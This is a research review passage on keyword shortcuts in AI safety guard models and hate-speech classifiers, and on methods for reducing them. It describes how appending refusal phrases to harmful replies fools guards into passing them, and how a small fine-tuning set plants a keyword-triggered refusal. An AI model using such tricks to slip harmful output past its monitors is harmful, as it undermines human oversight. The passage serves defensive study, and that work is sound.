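How much we can conclude about keyword dependence from this depends on the models' training data. Wang and colleagues write only that they fine-tuned the models "under the same evaluation scenarios", which may mean that they trained a separate version for each condition, including one on masked chats. The masked scores would then show how much information the remaining text holds, as in remove-and-retrain, and a version trained on ordinary chats might rely on the signal words as much as ever. If they trained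 each model once, on ordinary chats, the small gaps would be much better evidence of reduced dependence.

Three models scored slightly higher without the signal words than with them. Separate training could easily explain this, because two training runs often differ by a point or two, but so could chance in a single run. Researchers could settle the question by training one version of each model on ordinary chats and another on masked chats, then testing both versions on both kinds of text.

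The training labels came from a vote of 17 language models, so a model could also raise its F1 by learning to overreact to the same words as those 17 models.

### Subtracting the effect of the words

Unlike fine-tuning, which requires labelled data and access to the model's weights, counterfactual inference requires no training, because it only adjusts the scores that a trained classifier produces. Tasawong and colleagues applied it to WildGuard, using lists of the words that predict each label in WildGuard's training data.

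They first shuffled the words of a prompt, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps every keyword. They then ran the guard on the shuffled version and subtracted part of the resulting score from the original one:

corrected score = f(X) − α × λ × f(shuffled X)

Here f is the guard's raw score for a label, before conversion to a probability. The weight λ is based on the share of words in the prompt associated with that label, and α sets the strength of the correction. Tasawong and colleagues corrected for one label at a time by setting the other label's weight to zero.

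Suppose that a guard reads a harmless request for a social media campaign about obesity. It gives the label "harmful" a score of 2.0 and the label "safe" a score of 1.4, so it flags the request. The shuffled words score 2.5 for "harmful", and 30% of them are associated with harm. With λ = 0.3 and α = 1, the corrected harmful score is:

2.0 − 1 × 0.3 × 2.5 = 1.25

This is below 1.4, so the false alarm disappears. After the same correction, the classifier would still flag an openly harmful prompt with an original score of 4.0, but it would now miss a harmful prompt with the same scores as the obesity request.

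The results show this trade-off. The table gives WildGuard's average recall and precision over six benchmarks.

| Strength (α) | Correcting for harm-associated words: recall / precision | Correcting for safe-associated words: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 93.6% / 69.2% | 93.6% / 69.2% |
| 0.2 | 93.0% / 70.4% | 94.1% / 68.6% |
| 0.6 | 90.9% / 72.7% | 94.6% / 67.0% |
| 1.0 | 86.3% / 75.0% | 95.0% / 65.1% |

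At full strength, the correction for harm-associated words more than doubled the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard missed, from 6.4% to 13.7%. If the averages came from a single test with 1,000 harmful prompts, the guard would miss 73 more of them and raise about 129 fewer false alarms. The correction is worthwhile only if a missed prompt is less than about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm.

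A weak correction gives a better tradeoff between false alarms and misses than a strong one. Going from no correction to α = 0.2 removes about four false alarms for each additional miss, while going from 0.8 to 1.0 removes only about one. But a platform can also trade recall for precision by raising the guard's threshold, which is simpler and doesn't require running the guard twice on every prompt. The correction is useful only if it gives higher precision than a stricter threshold at the same recall.

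Shuffling is also a crude way to isolate a shortcut. A jumbled list with a weapon and a person's name in it still suggests a topic, so the subtraction removes some real evidence along with the shortcut. The guard may also react to the jumbled text because it is unfamiliar. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the correction does not help a guard identify a prompt's intent, and they recommend dealing with shortcuts during training instead.

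*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that avoids jumbled text by having a second model rewrite the input so that the shortcut feature changes. The method then takes a weighted average of the classifier's predictions for the different versions. For a swear word, this could mean averaging over versions with and without it. The right weights depend on the training data, which the user of a finished model may not have. The paper therefore sets out assumptions under which the weights can be recovered from the model's own token probabilities, along with tests for when those assumptions fail. The best version of the method outperformed other test-time methods and performed nearly as well as models fine-tuned on data without the shortcut.

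### Switching off the parts of a guard that cause the mistake

Feng and colleagues tried to modify guards internally so that a refusal phrase would no longer make them judge a harmful reply harmless. To measure the problem, they added three such phrases, one at a time, to harmful replies. The failure rate is the share of replies for which at least one phrase changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

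Feng and colleagues' repair leaves the guard's weights frozen and learns an on/off switch for each neuron and each attention head, a component that combines information from different words. The components left on must reproduce the guard's normal answers, while those switched off must reproduce the mistaken ones. A penalty keeps the switched-off group small. For most guards, the search used 300 cases in which a refusal phrase had caused a mistake, plus 150 ordinary examples to protect the guard's ability to recognise real refusals. The researchers then permanently disabled the switched-off components, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total, depending on the guard.

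Across seven guards, the average failure rate on WildGuard's test set fell by 79%, from 16.39% to 3.44%. The search used only phrases at the start of a reply, but the average also fell when the phrase came in the middle or at the end, and on two other datasets.

Feng and colleagues report that the repair broadly preserved the guards' normal performance. Average F1 on unaltered replies fell only from 75.3% to 75.0%, and average recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%. Judging by these scores, however, all seven guards also raised more false alarms. Each guard judged the same 1,406 harmless replies, and the number of wrong flags rose from 366 in total before the repair to 566 after it. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 accounted for nearly half of the increase. Part of the 79% reduction may therefore have come from the guards becoming more likely to flag any reply.

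A low failure rate can also be misleading because a reply that the guard already passes cannot count as a failure. When Feng and colleagues switched off only neurons in WildGuard, failures fell to zero, but recall on unaltered replies fell from 67% to 30%.

The same repair might work less well for explicit cues such as the word "suicide", because the components that respond to them may also be the ones a classifier needs to recognise real danger. A classifier can ignore a refusal with little loss of accuracy, because adding one to a harmful reply doesn't make the reply any safer.

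### Penalising the importance of a word

Researchers had tackled a similar problem in hate speech classifiers several years earlier. These models often flagged harmless sentences just because they named a religion, ethnicity or other group. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, added a penalty to the training of a BERT classifier:

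training loss = ordinary loss + α × Σ φ(w)²

The sum covers the listed group names in each text. The importance φ(w) is the change in the hate score when word w is masked, averaged over many versions of the surrounding words. The penalty therefore reduces almost the same quantity that a masking test measures. But because φ is an average, the model can still use the word in particular combinations with other words.

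Kennedy and colleagues trained the classifier on posts from the social network Gab, using a list of 25 group names. They tested it on other Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the same names. They assumed the articles were free of hate. For comparison, they also removed the names from the training and test texts. The scores are averages over ten training runs.

| Version of BERT | Recall, Gab | Precision, Gab | False alarms, news articles |
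|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66.8% | 69.9% | 22.2% |
| Group names removed | 60.1% | 67.6% | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.0% | 70.2% | 16.8% |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 69.4% | 64.3% | 9.9% |

The strong penalty reduced false alarms about as much as removing the names did, but recall was 9 points higher with the penalty. This makes sense because whether a hostile sentence is hate speech often depends on its target. The penalty's small gains in recall over the unchanged model could be due to chance, since recall varied by several points between runs.

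On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the strong penalty reduced the false alarm rate from 7.7% to 4.6%, while removing the names hardly changed the rate. The method needs a list of words chosen in advance, so it doesn't protect against shortcuts nobody has noticed. The reduction might also be smaller on social media posts, which read very differently from news articles.

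### Changing the training data

Very little data can create a keyword shortcut. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), researchers fine-tuned chat models on responses to 256 harmful requests. They added a refusal statement only when the request contained one chosen keyword, as about 51 did. The models then complied less often with harmless requests that contained the keyword, while their responses to other requests hardly changed.

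If the training data creates the shortcut, adding examples where it fails should help, and Feng and colleagues' results fit this idea. They also tested two guards trained on data from AEGIS2.0, whose developers had added 5,200 safe replies that did more than refuse, for example by explaining a danger or offering an alternative. Refusal phrases caused these guards to misclassify about 5% of harmful replies, compared with 38% for WildGuard. The guards also differ in other ways, so the extra data may not fully explain the difference.

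A more systematic approach is to train on pairs of nearly identical texts with different labels. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) tested this on the task of deciding how one sentence relates to another. The researchers revised sentences just enough to change the correct answer, so the words shared by both versions could no longer predict the answer.

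| Training data | Accuracy, original texts | Accuracy, revised texts |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original examples | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 examples, original and revised | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original examples | 90.4% | 64.3% |

Training on the 8,300 mixed examples gave slightly better results on revised texts than training on 60 times as many originals. But when the training sets were the same size, including revisions lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 4 points. Some of the gain on revised texts may also come from learning the style of the revisions, since the same editing process produced the training and test pairs.

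In hate speech data, if every edit makes a sentence harmless by changing the slur or the group name, the model learns that those words decide the label. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) found that classifiers trained on edited pairs could wrongly flag harmless uses of identity terms more often, and that mixing different kinds of edits reduced these errors.

Later results are also mixed. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025), training on edited examples generally improved F1, precision and recall slightly, perhaps only because it added data. Examples written by a language model were closer to correct Dutch than examples from simpler methods, but only the examples from simpler methods made the classifier treat social groups more equally. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), which did not concern harm, found that edited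 examples generally made models more robust on one task but less robust on the English part of another.

The extra examples need to include the harmless wording that the model has learned to associate with harm. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared two sets of harmless training data for chat models. One had about 22,000 general examples, and the other had 248 built from the harmless-sounding parts of harmful requests. The smaller set led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests.

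*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, describes a guard model trained on matched pairs on a large scale. For each narrow category of harm, the developers generated harmless prompts on the same topic, with much of the same vocabulary but a legitimate purpose such as legal analysis or journalism. They kept both prompts in a pair in the same data split, so that one could not be used for training and the other for testing.

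The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9% on seven benchmarks, ahead of guards up to 30 times its size. The developers did not report training the same guard without the pairs, so the pairs' contribution is unknown. The harmless prompts may also have taught the guard a new shortcut, which is to treat words typical of law or journalism as signs of safety. The developers tried to prevent this by also giving some harmful prompts educational or research pretexts.

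An early version of HaloGuard learned a new shortcut during training. The developers had translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, so the guard came to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It classified a Chinese sentence about nice weather as harmful with near certainty. Translating both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair reduced the problem, but on a multilingual benchmark the smaller version still wrongly flagged 69% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 63% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22% in English.

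### Why a classifier should still use explicit words

A classifier with no keyword dependence at all would ignore useful evidence. Suppose that the rest of a message suggests a 20% chance that the writer is in danger, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that, among messages like this one, an explicit cue is nine times as common when the writer is in danger as when they are not. Then:

odds with the cue = 1/4 × 9 = 9/4

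This probability is 69%. An ideal classifier would flag the message with the cue but might not flag it without the cue. A masking test would count that change as keyword dependence, even though both decisions would be correct.

The same word can be much weaker evidence elsewhere. Among players complaining about a lost game, the cue might be about as common in harmless messages as in dangerous ones. The ratio would then be close to 1, and the word should hardly affect the verdict. Training should therefore aim to make a word's influence depend on its context. Kennedy and colleagues' comparison supports this, since deleting the group names reduced recall and penalising their average importance did not.

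Making a classifier less sensitive to a word also doesn't teach it to recognise harm expressed without that word. Tasawong and colleagues' correction for harm-associated words was largest for prompts full of them and close to zero for prompts with almost none. It could remove false alarms but not help WildGuard catch the implicit requests it already missed. Kennedy and colleagues' penalty might do more, because words such as "poisoned" and "blamed" became more important to the classifier as the group names became less important. They did not report recall separately for implicit hate, so it is unknown whether the classifier caught more of it.
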